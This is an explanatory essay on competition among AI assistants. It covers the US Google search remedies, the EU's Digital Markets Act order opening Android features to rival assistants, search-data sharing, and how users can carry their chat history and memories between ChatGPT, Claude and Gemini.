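The government and the states think the remedies are too weak. In July 2026 they asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to uphold the finding against Google but reverse Mehta's decision to let it share search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states made the argument again in October, warning that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct," according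 to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

KGI, the Georgetown institute, similarly argues that data sharing can't work while Google's payments continue. Better data helps a rival answer questions, but the rival also needs users. If Google keeps buying the best positions, it will keep receiving most new searches and the data they generate. Mehta accepted part of this argument. He expected distributors to keep choosing Google even with more freedom, and he ordered data sharing partly because new contract rules alone wouldn't remove Google's advantages.

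The antitrust scholar Douglas Melamed and a co-author largely defend the judge's ruling. A payment ban could also leave some users with a search engine they like less, as in Allcott and colleagues' simulation. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, criticizes the remedies as too strict and objects to the data sharing.

The case for a payment ban is weaker for assistants than for search. ChatGPT became the leading assistant without being the default on most phones, so a developer can reach users without buying default placement. But Google could use its search profits to buy the placements from which people will open assistants in future, and a one-year contract is long enough for an assistant to collect a lot of context about its user. When the contract ends, a rival can bid for placement on the next phone, but many people who bought the last one will already have context in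 Gemini. The one-year limit on contracts was designed for search, where people lose almost nothing by switching.

Google wants the appeals court to throw out the finding of illegal monopoly. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's central argument, that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." The remedies lose their legal basis if Google wins on this point, but Google may have to stop paying for defaults if the government and the states win.

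The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to prioritize the appeals and hear oral argument as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A decision is therefore unlikely before 2027.

### Does any of this open Google's personal context?

The judgment doesn't give rival assistants access to the emails, files, photos or calendar that a person keeps with Google, nor does it give users a right to move that information.

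The data-sharing rules come closest, but they cover only data that a search engine collects when it interacts with a person's device. Google has to share the part of this data that helps to build or run the two search models, after applying the privacy protections, which should keep a rival from picking out Ruth's searches. The shared data doesn't include anything from her inbox.

The parties did argue about Gmail, but over which products the rules should cover. The government proposed rules for any product that uses generative AI. Google (2025) objected that it had put generative AI into every significant product it offers, including Gmail, where it can draft messages, and Drive, where it can summarise documents. It pointed out that the government had earlier told the court, "If it doesn't relate to Search, we're not interested in that." The government's lawyers said they hadn't meant to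 include such functions, and Mehta limited the rules to products whose main functions include answering a wide variety of questions from public information.

A broader definition would have restricted the deals through which Google distributes Gmail and similar products, but Google would still have controlled the data inside them. Even under the narrower definition, Google can't require a phone maker to accept Gemini as a condition of licensing Gmail or any other Google app.

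Mehta also declined to stop Google from favouring its own products. The government's proposed ban was about search and advertising, so it might not have covered Gemini's use of Gmail. But without any such ban, Google is free under the judgment to give Gemini better access to personal data than it gives ChatGPT. Rivals and Ruth can complain to the technical committee, but the judgment gives them no other rights.

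These limits follow from what the government proved, which was that Google had used contracts to protect its search monopoly. The government didn't try to prove that Google had illegally withheld personal data from other assistants, so Mehta had no finding to support an order about that data.

If OpenAI outbids Google to have the power button on Ruth's next phone open ChatGPT, she may use ChatGPT more often and tell it more about herself. ChatGPT will still need her permission and a connector that works on Google's terms to read her Gmail. It will be able to read her screen or act in her other apps only as far as Android allows, and the judgment sets no rules for that access.

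## Can rival assistants get the same access to the phone as the owner's own?

The European Union sets rules for that access. Its Digital Markets Act, passed in 2022, puts special duties on *gatekeepers*, the large platform companies that other businesses rely on to reach customers. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Act, ordered Google to open 11 Android features to rival assistants. Until now, most of them have been available only to Gemini.

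The order applies Article 6(7) of the Act, which requires a gatekeeper that controls an operating system to let other companies use, free of charge, the same hardware and software features that its own services use. The gatekeeper may protect the integrity of the system, but only with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate, and it must justify them.

Google has had to follow this rule on Android since March 2024, but the article is general and doesn't mention wake words or screen contents. The Commission can hold specification proceedings to spell out what a duty means in practice. The European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026) describes these as a formal version of its dialogue with a gatekeeper, limited to six months. The Commission opened the Android proceedings on 27 January 2026 and published draft measures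 on 27 April. Such proceedings lead to a binding order, but the Commission doesn't use them to decide whether a company has broken the law or to impose fines, according to its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

### What Google has to open

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers about the Android order, sorts the features into four groups. For five of the features, Google may require a rival to get a certificate first.

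| Group | Feature | What it allows | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking the assistant | Home button or navigation handle | Holding it down opens the assistant on top of the current app | No |
| | Always-on wake word | The phone listens for the assistant's name, even with the screen off | No |
| Context | Data that apps store on the phone | The assistant searches it all in one place | Yes |
| | Context-aware intelligence | The assistant uses the screen, location and other signals to offer help unasked | Yes |
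| | Ambient data | The assistant receives live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Acting | Structured integration | The assistant calls functions that an app provides, such as "send a message" | Yes |
| | Screen automation | The assistant operates an app in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| | System integration | The assistant changes phone settings | Yes |
| Resources | Models already on the phone | The assistant uses Google's on-device models, including Gemini Nano | No |
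| | Rivals' own models | The assistant runs its own model on the phone's hardware | No |
| | Background execution | The assistant keeps working when nobody is looking at it | No |

Some of these sound minor but are hard to replace. Scott Morton (2026) explains in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* that Gemini's wake word runs on a separate, always-listening processor that Google had closed to other companies. Google also let only the default assistant use AppSearch, Android's index of app data. Only one assistant can be the default, so a rival couldn't use the index alongside Gemini. Under the order, Google can no longer make access depend on being the default.

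### Booking a taxi from a message

Suppose Ruth has an Android phone, and a client texts her the name of a restaurant. With Gemini, she can hold down the home button and ask for a taxi. Gemini reads the restaurant's name from the screen, opens the taxi app in the background and fills in the destination. With ChatGPT, she has to open the ChatGPT app, paste in the message, ask for the address and enter it in the taxi app herself.

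Once Google has carried out the order, ChatGPT could handle the task like this:

1. Ruth says ChatGPT's wake word or holds down the home button.
2. ChatGPT receives the contents of the screen and picks out the restaurant and the time. To find her hotel, it searches the data that her travel app stores on the phone.
3. If the taxi app offers a booking function, ChatGPT calls it. If not, ChatGPT taps through the app in a virtual window while Ruth answers her client.
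4. ChatGPT keeps running in the background and tells her when the car is near.

Several parties have to agree to this. Ruth must consent to each kind of access. The travel app's developer decides whether to share its stored data, and the taxi company decides whether to offer a booking function. If Google requires a certificate, ChatGPT also needs one before it can search the stored data or act in the taxi app.

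The order also requires Google to make its own apps, including Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone, available to rivals through Android's integration channels. The American judgment gives ChatGPT no comparable access. It isn't yet clear how much of a person's email rivals will be able to access under the order, because it covers functions on the phone, while a long Gmail archive is mostly stored on Google's servers.

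The order also doesn't give ChatGPT what Gemini has already stored about Ruth. Other rules, including the Act's duty on data portability, determine whether she can move that data. Google's assistant would therefore lose much of its advantage in the context it can reach but keep its advantage in the context it has stored.

Phone makers can also still choose the default assistant and charge for the position. Ruth already prefers ChatGPT, so she would benefit as soon as it worked properly on her phone. Someone who never thinks about assistants would probably keep using Gemini, just as many people in the American search experiment stayed with the search engine they already had.

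### The deadlines

Press reports differ on when the changes start. Some give July 2027, based on the Commission's press release, which says users will start to benefit then. The Commission's fuller account ties the changes to new versions of Android and gives final dates.

| Latest date | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft terms for certification and invite comments |
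| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final terms and start accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 (Android 18) | Open the 11 features |
| 1 August 2028 (Android 19) | Let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time |

The changes must also reach Android phones from other manufacturers, and Google has to do the work itself. Nobody has to add new hardware, so a cheap phone without a suitable chip, for instance, won't get an always-on wake word.

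### How much control does Google keep?

The April draft was stricter and gave Google until 1 January 2027 for most features. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, finds that the final text gives Google more discretion and outsiders less information than the draft did.

The scope changed little between the draft and the final text. The draft listed 13 features. The final text has 11 by the Commission's count and 12 by the commentary's, apparently because the Commission treats access to Google's own apps as part of structured integration. Proactive suggestions no longer have their own heading, but rivals can still offer them under context-aware intelligence.

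Certification matters more. Google can certify rivals itself or approve outside bodies to do it. It can also revoke certificates, and it appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if Google has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users serious and immediate harm. The certification criteria include "advanced reasoning capabilities" and being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks." No simple test can settle whether an assistant meets either criterion, so whoever certifies it, possibly Google, has to use judgment.

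Wolters Kluwer sees a contradiction with the Commission's earlier order to Apple, which said that a gatekeeper can't have discretion over which companies benefit from Article 6(7). The Commission also concluded then that the Act's drafters had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for refusing access, but kept only system integrity. Wolters Kluwer thinks the change is most likely because the Commission considers AI agents riskier than the connected devices in the Apple case.

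That would be reasonable, because an assistant that operates a banking app might empty someone's bank account, which a badly made pair of headphones can't do. The idea also wasn't entirely new in July. Scott Morton notes that the April draft already allowed Google to set eligibility criteria. The Commission has also limited the scheme. Google's conditions must be objective and non-discriminatory, it can't add commercial requirements, and applicants must get an answer within four weeks.

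The scheme's restrictiveness will depend on the terms Google publishes in February. To meet one criterion in the order, a developer must show that it keeps up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and has procedures for testing its assistant against them. OpenAI could easily pay for a security team to do this. A company of ten people might not be able to, in which case only a few large developers would get access to the phone.

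Outsiders will also find it harder to check whether Google complies. The draft required public versions of five kinds of progress report, including a monthly one. The final text requires a public version of only the last report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others.

The technical duties are also looser. For wake words, the draft required Google to create or open an API, a documented interface that any developer can call and test. The final text requires only that rivals can install their own sound models. Google could meet this requirement in several ways, some of them harder for outsiders to examine. The Commission will therefore have to look for problems itself more often, including some that rivals could have found sooner with an API.

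### Google's objections

In September Google appealed against the Android order and a companion order on search data. Oliver Bethell, its senior director for competition, said the orders would "weaken vital security protections on Android" and expose private searches, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Google also says Android is already open.

Android is open in that anyone can install ChatGPT on an Android phone. But an installed app can't use the home button, the wake word or other apps the way Gemini does, and the order is about those functions.

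The security objection is more serious. Each additional assistant that can read messages and act in other apps gives attackers another way in, for example through a connected app. The Commission relies on several safeguards. Users must consent to each feature for each assistant, and Google can require certificates for the five features in the table. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and its Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security standards for digital products, still apply. Bethell didn't say which of Android's protections would remain too weak with these safeguards in place. Google's concern might be justified for ambient data, which includes live sound and pictures but needs no certificate.

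Alphabet and Google Ireland brought the Android case, T-639/26, before the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026. They are asking the court to annul the Android decision in full or in part, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Google has appealed the search-data order separately, as Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* confirms.

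Google also asked the court to suspend the search order until the judges decide. In The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), a spokesperson said such interim measures are for cases with a risk of serious harm, and gave the search data as an example. Going to court doesn't by itself suspend a Commission decision, so Google still has to prepare Android for the 2027 deadline.

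### Search data for chatbots

The companion order applies Article 6(11), which requires Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines on fair terms. Google had already offered such data, but the offer excluded chatbots, and Google's method removed 90% to 100% of unique queries. Hardly anyone took up the offer. Desfontaines, a privacy expert who advised the Commission, said Google's choices made the data "all but useless for optimizing a search engine" (quoted in PPC Land, *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*).

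Chatbots that can search the web can now qualify for Google's search data under the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. The company offering the chatbot needs at least 50,000 monthly users of its search service in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years or, if it is younger than that, have raised more than €50 million. Google can exclude companies under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses a serious security risk.

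Recipients get the queries, the language and type of device, the links people saw, the ranking of those links, and what people clicked on. The data arrives at least seven days after the search, and each company can receive it for up to five years. The American judgment, by comparison, guarantees only two releases of user data in six years. The price covers Google's extra costs and a reasonable return on the capital it needs to share the data.

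Google has to anonymise the data in three main steps. Suppose Ruth searches for vegetarian restaurants in Lisbon and then for her own full name.

1. Google removes usernames, IP addresses and exact times, so nobody can easily tell that the two searches came from the same person.
2. It deletes very long queries and those with rare terms, such as most full names, street addresses and passwords. The search for Ruth's name disappears.
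3. It makes details such as location less precise, or deletes the query, until each user belongs to a group of at least 1,000 with the same location, device type and language. For 95% of users, the group has at least 29,000 members.

Google can leave a search for the footballer Kylian Mbappé in the data it shares, because it only has to hide the identity of the person who typed the query. Recipients must still handle information about Mbappé under the GDPR.

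Contracts also protect the data. Recipients must keep it apart from their other data and may not try to identify anyone. Auditors check recipients before they receive anything, again within six months, and then every year. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission hits the nail on the head* notes that the final text no longer claims that altering the data is enough to reduce the risk of re-identification to a residual level. Part of the protection therefore depends on companies following their contracts.

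Google's privacy argument is stronger here than in the Android case, because Ruth can refuse an assistant access to her phone but nobody will ask her about the search data. A leak also couldn't be undone. But Bethell exaggerates in describing the data as people's private search history, because recipients get separate queries with no link between them, and the most revealing ones are missing.

The data should help an assistant find current web pages, since recipients can use it to improve how they rank and retrieve results. They may not use it to train general-purpose AI models or build advertising profiles. The data contains nothing that would help an assistant know Ruth better. Unlike the Android order, this order concerns learning across users.

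### The economic case for acting early

Scott Morton, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, supports the Android order because most people carry only one phone, and an assistant has to work well on that phone to be much use to them. Google and Apple control nearly all the phones in Europe, so either could make a rival's assistant worse without improving its own.

Users would then move to the assistant that works, and its developer would learn from their conversations and pull further ahead, as Scott Morton thinks Google did in search. She thinks more than a decade of enforcement in Europe and the United States did little to reduce Google's search monopoly, and concludes that preventing a monopoly in assistants would be cheaper and more likely to succeed.

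Market evidence so far only partly supports her view. ChatGPT took the lead without controlling a home button or a wake word, but mainly by answering questions and drafting text, which an ordinary app can do. A rival without access to the phone can barely compete at ordering food or booking taxis inside other apps.

Scott Morton also expects equal access to draw AI companies to Europe, which receives 6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, compared with 61% for the United States. This is less convincing, because the order depends on where the phones are, so a developer in San Francisco gets the same access to European users as one in Paris. OpenAI may gain the most in the short term.

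ITIF (2026), the Washington think tank that also opposed the American data sharing, argued in comments on the April draft that the rules would discourage innovation across Android and turn Google into something like a public utility. When Google adds a function to any of the 11 features, it must give rivals free access at the same time as Gemini. Google then has less reason to develop new functions, because it gets no head start. Scott Morton replies to such criticism that the rules don't impose prices, but requiring free access sets the price at zero.

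How much Google would cut back depends on what it earns from a better phone. It makes money from searches and app sales on Android whichever assistant people use, so it would keep some incentive to improve the phone.

Before the final decision, Scott Morton expected the measures to prevent a monopoly if the Commission adopted and enforced them as drafted. The final text gives Google seven more months for most features and more control over the most valuable ones. The extra time matters if the market can tip as fast as she fears.

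### Apple keeps its new Siri out of Europe

Article 6(7) also binds Apple. The Commission issued two orders to Apple under it, one on how Apple handles requests for access and one on the access itself, as Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none* recounts. When Apple later announced its rebuilt Siri, in June 2026, it said the Act would delay the assistant's release on iPhones and iPads in the EU. The Commission had reportedly told Apple it could offer the new Siri only if it let other assistants interoperate with the iPhone's system.

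Apple often argues that opening its system to outsiders would harm privacy and security. Scott Morton rejects this for assistants. She points out that users ask for a product that reads their email, that Apple could set standards for outside companies, and that it has in effect already opened its system to Google by building Siri on Gemini.

The last point is the weakest. Apple says Google supplies a model but doesn't receive the user's messages, whereas a rival with full access to the iPhone might send them to its own servers. Her legal argument is stronger. Apple has to offer rivals any iPhone feature that Siri can use, no matter whose model Siri runs on.

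Article 6(7) entitles rivals to what the gatekeeper's own services have, so a gatekeeper can avoid sharing a new feature by not offering it. Apple has responded this way. For now, iPhone owners in the EU can't use the new Siri, and rivals don't get its access to the phone either. Scott Morton expects Apple to lose customers if Android phones offer a choice of capable assistants, which would pressure it to change course.

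She also wants the Commission to investigate Apple's deal with Google. Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year for its position in search, many times what Apple reportedly pays for Gemini. Google could raise its search payment to cover what Apple pays for Gemini. It would then be paying Apple to use Gemini, much as it has paid Apple to use its search engine.

### Meta and WhatsApp

Meta's dispute with rival chatbots is over an app, WhatsApp, rather than an operating system. In October 2025 Meta changed the app's business terms to exclude companies whose main product there is a general-purpose chatbot. The ban took effect for existing chatbots, including ChatGPT, on 15 January 2026, while Meta's own assistant stayed in the app.

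The Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 under ordinary competition law, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms there. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta it planned to impose interim measures. In March Meta said it would readmit rivals in Europe for a year, for a fee.

In a competition case like this one, the Commission has to show that a company is dominant and has abused its position. Under Article 6(7) it doesn't have to show either, and the company must provide access free of charge. Less context is at stake on WhatsApp, however, because a chatbot there sees the messages people send to it but not their conversations with friends. The ban mainly deprived OpenAI of a convenient way to reach users.

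### More companies reading the same messages

Equal access to Android lets more companies compete, but it also lets them read the same sensitive information. From 2028, Ruth could have ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all listening for their names, and use each for different tasks. Each would need access to her messages and calendar to be much help, so three developers' assistants could read what only Google's could before. Her client and her boss wrote many of those messages, and nobody will ask for their consent. If Ruth later stops using two of the assistants, their developers may keep the data they have already stored.

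More competition could also improve privacy. Until now, an Android user who wanted an assistant to act in her apps has had to accept Google's terms. Under the order, a rival could offer the same help with a model that runs on the phone and keeps her messages there. Zou's survey suggests that people value this privacy, so they might buy such a product if it worked well enough.

The Commission expects users to decide which developers to trust, but Zou found that many users don't know how developers use their chats. The order also forbids Google from putting rivals through extra steps that don't apply to Gemini. Scott Morton supports this ban because platforms have used long series of warnings to put people off competing products. But the ban also means that an unknown developer can ask for the microphone and camera on the same terms as Google, without first getting a certificate.

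## Can users take their context with them when they switch?

The Android order will let a rival assistant reach Ruth's messages and calendar, but it won't move the chats and memories she has built up in ChatGPT. If she lives in Europe or California, she has a separate legal right to a copy of some of this material. Google, Anthropic and Meta also offer tools that load a user's old context into their own assistants.

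### The right to a copy

Article 20 of the EU's GDPR lets people obtain the personal data they have "provided" to a company and give it to another. The first company must supply the data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and people can ask it to send the data directly to the second where technically feasible. The right applies when the first company processes the data automatically and relies on the person's consent or on a contract with them.

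European regulators interpret "provided" broadly enough to include observed data, such as a search history or a fitness tracker's pulse readings, but not inferred data, such as a credit score. The AI Downside's blog post *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) concludes that an assistant's own output often falls outside the right as well.

| What ChatGPT holds about Ruth | Does Article 20 cover it? |
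|---|---|
| Her messages in a chat log | Yes |
| ChatGPT's replies in the same log | Doubtful, because ChatGPT generated them |
| A memory she asked it to save, such as her diet | Yes |
| A memory it saved unprompted | Probably, if it repeats what she said; no, if it is a conclusion about her |
| The profile it writes and updates by itself | Mostly no |

Most saved memories belong in the fourth row. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users and found 2,050 saved memories, 96% of which ChatGPT had created without an explicit request. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some indirect ones, but probably too few to change the overall result.

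OpenAI gives users more of their chat logs than Article 20 clearly requires. The files that Dash and colleagues studied contained ChatGPT's replies as well as the users' messages.

The participants had obtained these files through a different right, the Article 15 right of access, which covers all the personal data a company holds about someone, including inferences. Article 15 doesn't require a format designed for transfer, but the format matters less now than when the EU wrote the law, because a language model can read almost any text. If Ruth can see her profile, she can paste it into Claude, though the summary OpenAI shows her may be incomplete.

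Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act is stronger than Article 20. It requires a gatekeeper to give users, and any company they authorise, continuous and real-time access to their data for free, including data they provided and data generated by their use of the service. Ruth could authorise Claude once and it would keep receiving new data, whereas under Article 20 she has to ask again whenever she wants a newer copy.

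But this duty applies only to services for which the Commission has designated a gatekeeper. Google's include Search, YouTube and Maps, but the Commission decided in 2023 not to designate Gmail. The Act lists virtual assistants as a kind of service it can cover. When the Commission reviewed the Act, the Open Markets Institute and others asked it to designate assistants and chatbots, according to the Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026). If the Commission designated ChatGPT, Ruth's new conversations could reach Claude as she wrote them. OpenAI could still argue that its inferences about her aren't data she generated.

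In the United States, the relevant rules come from the states. Utah's Digital Choice Act imposes substantial portability duties, but only for social media. California's privacy law covers assistants because it applies to large companies in general. It entitles residents to a copy of their personal data, in a portable format where feasible, including the inferences a company uses to build a profile. On paper, Californians can therefore claim more of their profiles than they could under Article 20.

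Consumer Reports' *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data* found that a quarter of companies and a third of data brokers failed to fulfil requests made under state privacy laws. These figures aren't specific to AI assistants.

None of these laws makes a new assistant accept the data. Developers have chosen to do that themselves.

### Moving from ChatGPT to Claude

Suppose Ruth decides to move to Claude. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* describes the steps:

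1. In Claude's memory settings, she starts an import and copies a prompt that Anthropic has written.
2. She checks that ChatGPT's memory is on and pastes the prompt into a new chat there.
3. ChatGPT writes a summary of what it knows about her.
4. She pastes the summary into Claude's import field and confirms.
5. Claude adds it to memory, which can take up to 24 hours.

In the prompt recorded in mguhlin's blog post *Trying Out Claude's Import Tool*, the user tells the old assistant that they are leaving, then asks for "every memory you have stored about me" and anything else it has learned from past conversations.

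OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to cooperate for this to work. OpenAI would find it hard to block, because people have good reasons to ask ChatGPT what it knows about them even if they plan to stay. But Ruth has to rely on ChatGPT to write a good summary, and she can't check it against a complete list of what it knows about her. Engadget suggests choosing ChatGPT's slower "Thinking" mode to get a more thorough summary, so the quality can depend on her settings.

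Google announced its own tools in March 2026. In the announcement, *Make the switch*, Sanglaji explains that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". One tool works like Claude's, with a prompt and a pasted summary. The other imports the conversations themselves. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users download their history from ChatGPT or Claude as a ZIP file and upload it to Gemini. A file can be up to 5 GB, users can upload five a day, and the process may take a day. Afterwards they can search their old chats in Gemini and continue them.

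According to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), Meta also accepts chat files from other services, while Claude takes only a summary. For Ruth, this is the main difference between the tools. A summary takes a few minutes and is short enough for her to read before sharing it. A chat file can contain years of conversations, which few people would reread.

Google's import tools for Gemini exclude work, school and supervised accounts, and anyone under 18. Google's instructions also excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, so the people with the strongest legal right to take their chats out of ChatGPT were among those who couldn't load them into Gemini. Google has since extended the tools to the UK (*Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*).

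### What survives the move

| Ruth's context in ChatGPT | With a pasted summary | With a chat file |
|---|---|---|
| Her boss likes bullet points | Survives if ChatGPT lists it | Survives in the chats |
| What she told ChatGPT in March about a promise to a client | Probably lost, or reduced to a line | Survives in full |
| ChatGPT's guess that a project is late | Survives if ChatGPT lists it | The new assistant must work it out again |
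| Permission to read her Gmail | Lost | Lost |
| Separate projects with their own memory | Merged into one text | She has to set them up again |
| A task that starts when a certain email arrives | Lost | Lost |

Some of the losses are small. Ruth can reconnect Gmail in a few minutes. She may even prefer to grant permission again, since she might not want Claude to have everything she let ChatGPT read.

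Users lose more context when they switch agents than when they switch chatbots. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the software around the model that holds its tools, memory, files and permissions. The initiative, a nonprofit that works with technology companies on data transfers, thinks chat histories are the manageable part, because developers know where they are and could agree on a common format. What an agent has learned about a person may be spread across the harness, in forms that another company's harness can't use.

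If ChatGPT prepares Ruth's monthly report, for example, the routine may depend on a saved template, an instruction about which figures to leave out and permission to open one folder. A summary might mention the report but omit all three, and she wouldn't find out until the end of the month.

### Can a new assistant rebuild the profile?

An assistant's inferences about a user come largely from conversations, so a rival with the same conversations could make many of the same inferences. Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the memories ChatGPT had saved were based directly on what the user had told it. The other 16% may include mistakes that a user would not want to keep.

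The researchers also trained and prompted three fairly small open models to write memories from the same conversations. These memories had about 60% semantic similarity to ChatGPT's own. That measures how close two texts are in meaning, so it doesn't show that the models recovered 60% of the memories or of their value to the user. Still, imitating ChatGPT's memory doesn't seem to require access to OpenAI's systems, and a leading developer's current model should do better than the ones in the experiment.

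This makes the legal exclusion of inferred data less serious than it looks. Ruth has a right under Article 20 to the messages that led ChatGPT to conclude that she avoids conflict with her boss, though she may have no right to the conclusion itself. The exclusion matters more for conclusions drawn from other sources, such as her Gmail, because a rival would have to read the email again to reach the same conclusion.

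It also gives chat files an advantage over summaries. In the earlier example, Ruth switched once 60% of her context's value carried over. A summary that leaves out rare but important facts might not reach that level. A complete history has a better chance, if the new assistant can find the right passage when she needs it.

The Social Science Research Council's *The Memory Walled Garden* (2025) raises a different objection to exports, that each one is only a snapshot. This is mainly a problem for people who use different assistants for different tasks, rather than for someone who leaves ChatGPT for good. If Ruth keeps ChatGPT for email and uses Gemini for planning, Gemini's copy is out of date by the next morning. Google lets users upload a newer file, which adds the new conversations and overwrites the old copies, but they have to request and upload each one by hand.

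### Why challengers build import tools

Android Authority describes Google's import tools as a response to ChatGPT's head start in stored memories and chats. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The New AI Chatbot Battleground* adds that Google already has distribution through Android and Chrome, but that people don't use Gemini regularly enough.

A tool that transfers context equally well in both directions still favours the smaller company. In Zou's survey, about 58 of every 100 users relied mainly on ChatGPT and 25 on Gemini. Suppose easier transfers led 4% of each group to move to the other assistant. ChatGPT would lose 2.3 users to Gemini and gain 1.0. The exchange is more lopsided when the challenger is smaller, so Anthropic has an even stronger reason than Google to make moving easy.

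Each developer would do best if users could import all their context but export none of it. But Anthropic lets Claude users both import and export their memory, according to the Data Transfer Initiative. People can also move their context from Gemini to Claude with the same copied prompt that works for ChatGPT.

OpenAI lets users download their chats, but it has less to gain from imports. Accounts of the import tools from September and October 2026 mention Google, Anthropic and Meta, but not OpenAI. The Data Transfer Initiative says a post about portable memory on OpenAI's developer forum drew little interest. Someone moving to ChatGPT can still paste in a summary and ask ChatGPT to remember it, and in 2025 OpenAI suggested uploading an exported history to an ordinary chat. The Social Science Research Council calls this a "hacky workaround" because a long history may not fit in the context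 window.

The leader has some reason to help people leave. A careful buyer will commit to ChatGPT more readily if she knows she can take her context with her, and a company choosing an assistant for a thousand employees may insist on being able to do so. But most individuals probably don't think that far ahead when they choose, as the economics of switching suggested.

The challengers might not keep offering these tools either. Google's *ICYMI* (2026) was still promoting the company's tools in November. If Gemini overtook ChatGPT, Google would have more users to lose than to win, and it could let the tools get worse without withdrawing them. An export that arrives late or changes format every month would do most of the harm that withdrawing it would. The Data Transfer Initiative welcomes the present exports but says it can't be certain they will continue. A legal duty would be useful mainly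 as insurance, because it would bind whichever company is ahead.

### A portable dossier

A complete chat history can reveal a lot about a user, which makes it valuable to a new assistant but also dangerous if someone misuses it. In Dash and colleagues' sample, 52% of the saved memories contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in career decisions. About 35% of the participants had health information in ChatGPT's memory, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to save such details unless the user asked. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the memories, and its labels matched the human reviewers' only 74% of the time.

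A user who switches assistants has few convenient ways to keep a medical scare out of the new one. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, she can either move everything, including the health scare, her job search and the argument with her sister, or move nothing.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights nonprofit, built a tool called Selective Memory that lets people choose what to take from their old conversations to a new assistant. It searches an exported ChatGPT or Claude file for keywords and patterns that suggest health, money, location or other sensitive subjects. The tool runs on the user's own computer, and the file never passes through CDT. The user reviews the flagged conversations, removes or redacts what she likes, and saves the edited file for the new assistant.

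Keyword rules are easy to inspect, but they will make mistakes. They may miss a conversation about leaving a husband because it never contains the word "divorce", and flag one about a novel's plot because it contains the word twenty times. A language model would probably judge better, but a good one is harder to run on an ordinary laptop, and sending the file to a company's server would defeat the purpose.

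The categories also depend on where someone lives. Lena Slachmuijlder, who wrote the Tech and Social Cohesion article and works on peacebuilding, points out that ethnicity, religion or attendance at a protest can be dangerous to reveal in places such as Goma or Aleppo. Because CDT published the code, local groups could add their own rules. The tool currently requires users to install Python, a programming language, and to go through conversations one at a time. Few people will do this. CDT presents the tool as a demonstration to push developers to build the same step into their own products.

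Filtering can't remove every risk, because the risk starts when the user downloads the record. Slachmuijlder warns that a readable record of everything a person has told an assistant could incriminate them if someone searched their phone at a checkpoint. In her words, "a portable profile is also a portable dossier." A jealous partner or a thief who found Ruth's laptop unlocked could also get a summary of her private life in a minute, using the same prompt that helps her move to Claude.

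After Ruth imports her ChatGPT history into Gemini, OpenAI still has the original, Google has a copy, and another copy stays in her downloads folder until she deletes it. Google saves imported chats in the user's activity record and uses them to improve its services, including by training models, though users can delete the chats. Even if Ruth switched off training in ChatGPT, Google may now use the same conversations to train Gemini.

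Some of the material in Ruth's chats isn't only hers, such as her client's messages and her firm's quarterly figures. Under Article 20, portability must not harm the rights of other people, but the import includes no step for consulting her client. Google excludes work accounts, but Ruth can still import the figures if she discussed them in a personal ChatGPT account and moves them to a personal Gemini account.

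The receiving company may also be careless or dishonest. The Data Transfer Initiative uses a registry to vet companies before they receive direct transfers, checking how they store data and whether their consent screens match what they do with it. This vetting can't stop users from giving their whole history to an unknown app themselves.

Dash and colleagues tried to limit the problem before a sensitive memory exists. They trained models to warn users what an assistant might infer from a question and to suggest another wording. More than 94% of the reworded questions no longer linked the sensitive detail to the user, and they kept roughly the same meaning. For instance, asking about "a person with ADHD" instead of "my ADHD" would usually get an equally useful answer. But a user who always did this would lose some of the personal help that memory is meant to provide.

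### Keeping memory outside the assistant

Ruth wouldn't need to export her memories if an assistant never held the only copy. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025), a policy brief for the Social Science Research Council, proposes building such a system on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's open standard for connecting models to outside tools. Assistants already use MCP to request data from services such as GitHub and Google Drive. Under the proposal, they would also answer such requests, so one assistant could retrieve what another has stored about a user they share.

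In one version, memory sits in a separate service that the user chooses:

1. Ruth signs up with a memory service and connects both ChatGPT and Claude to it.
2. ChatGPT learns that her client has moved a deadline and writes the new date to the service.
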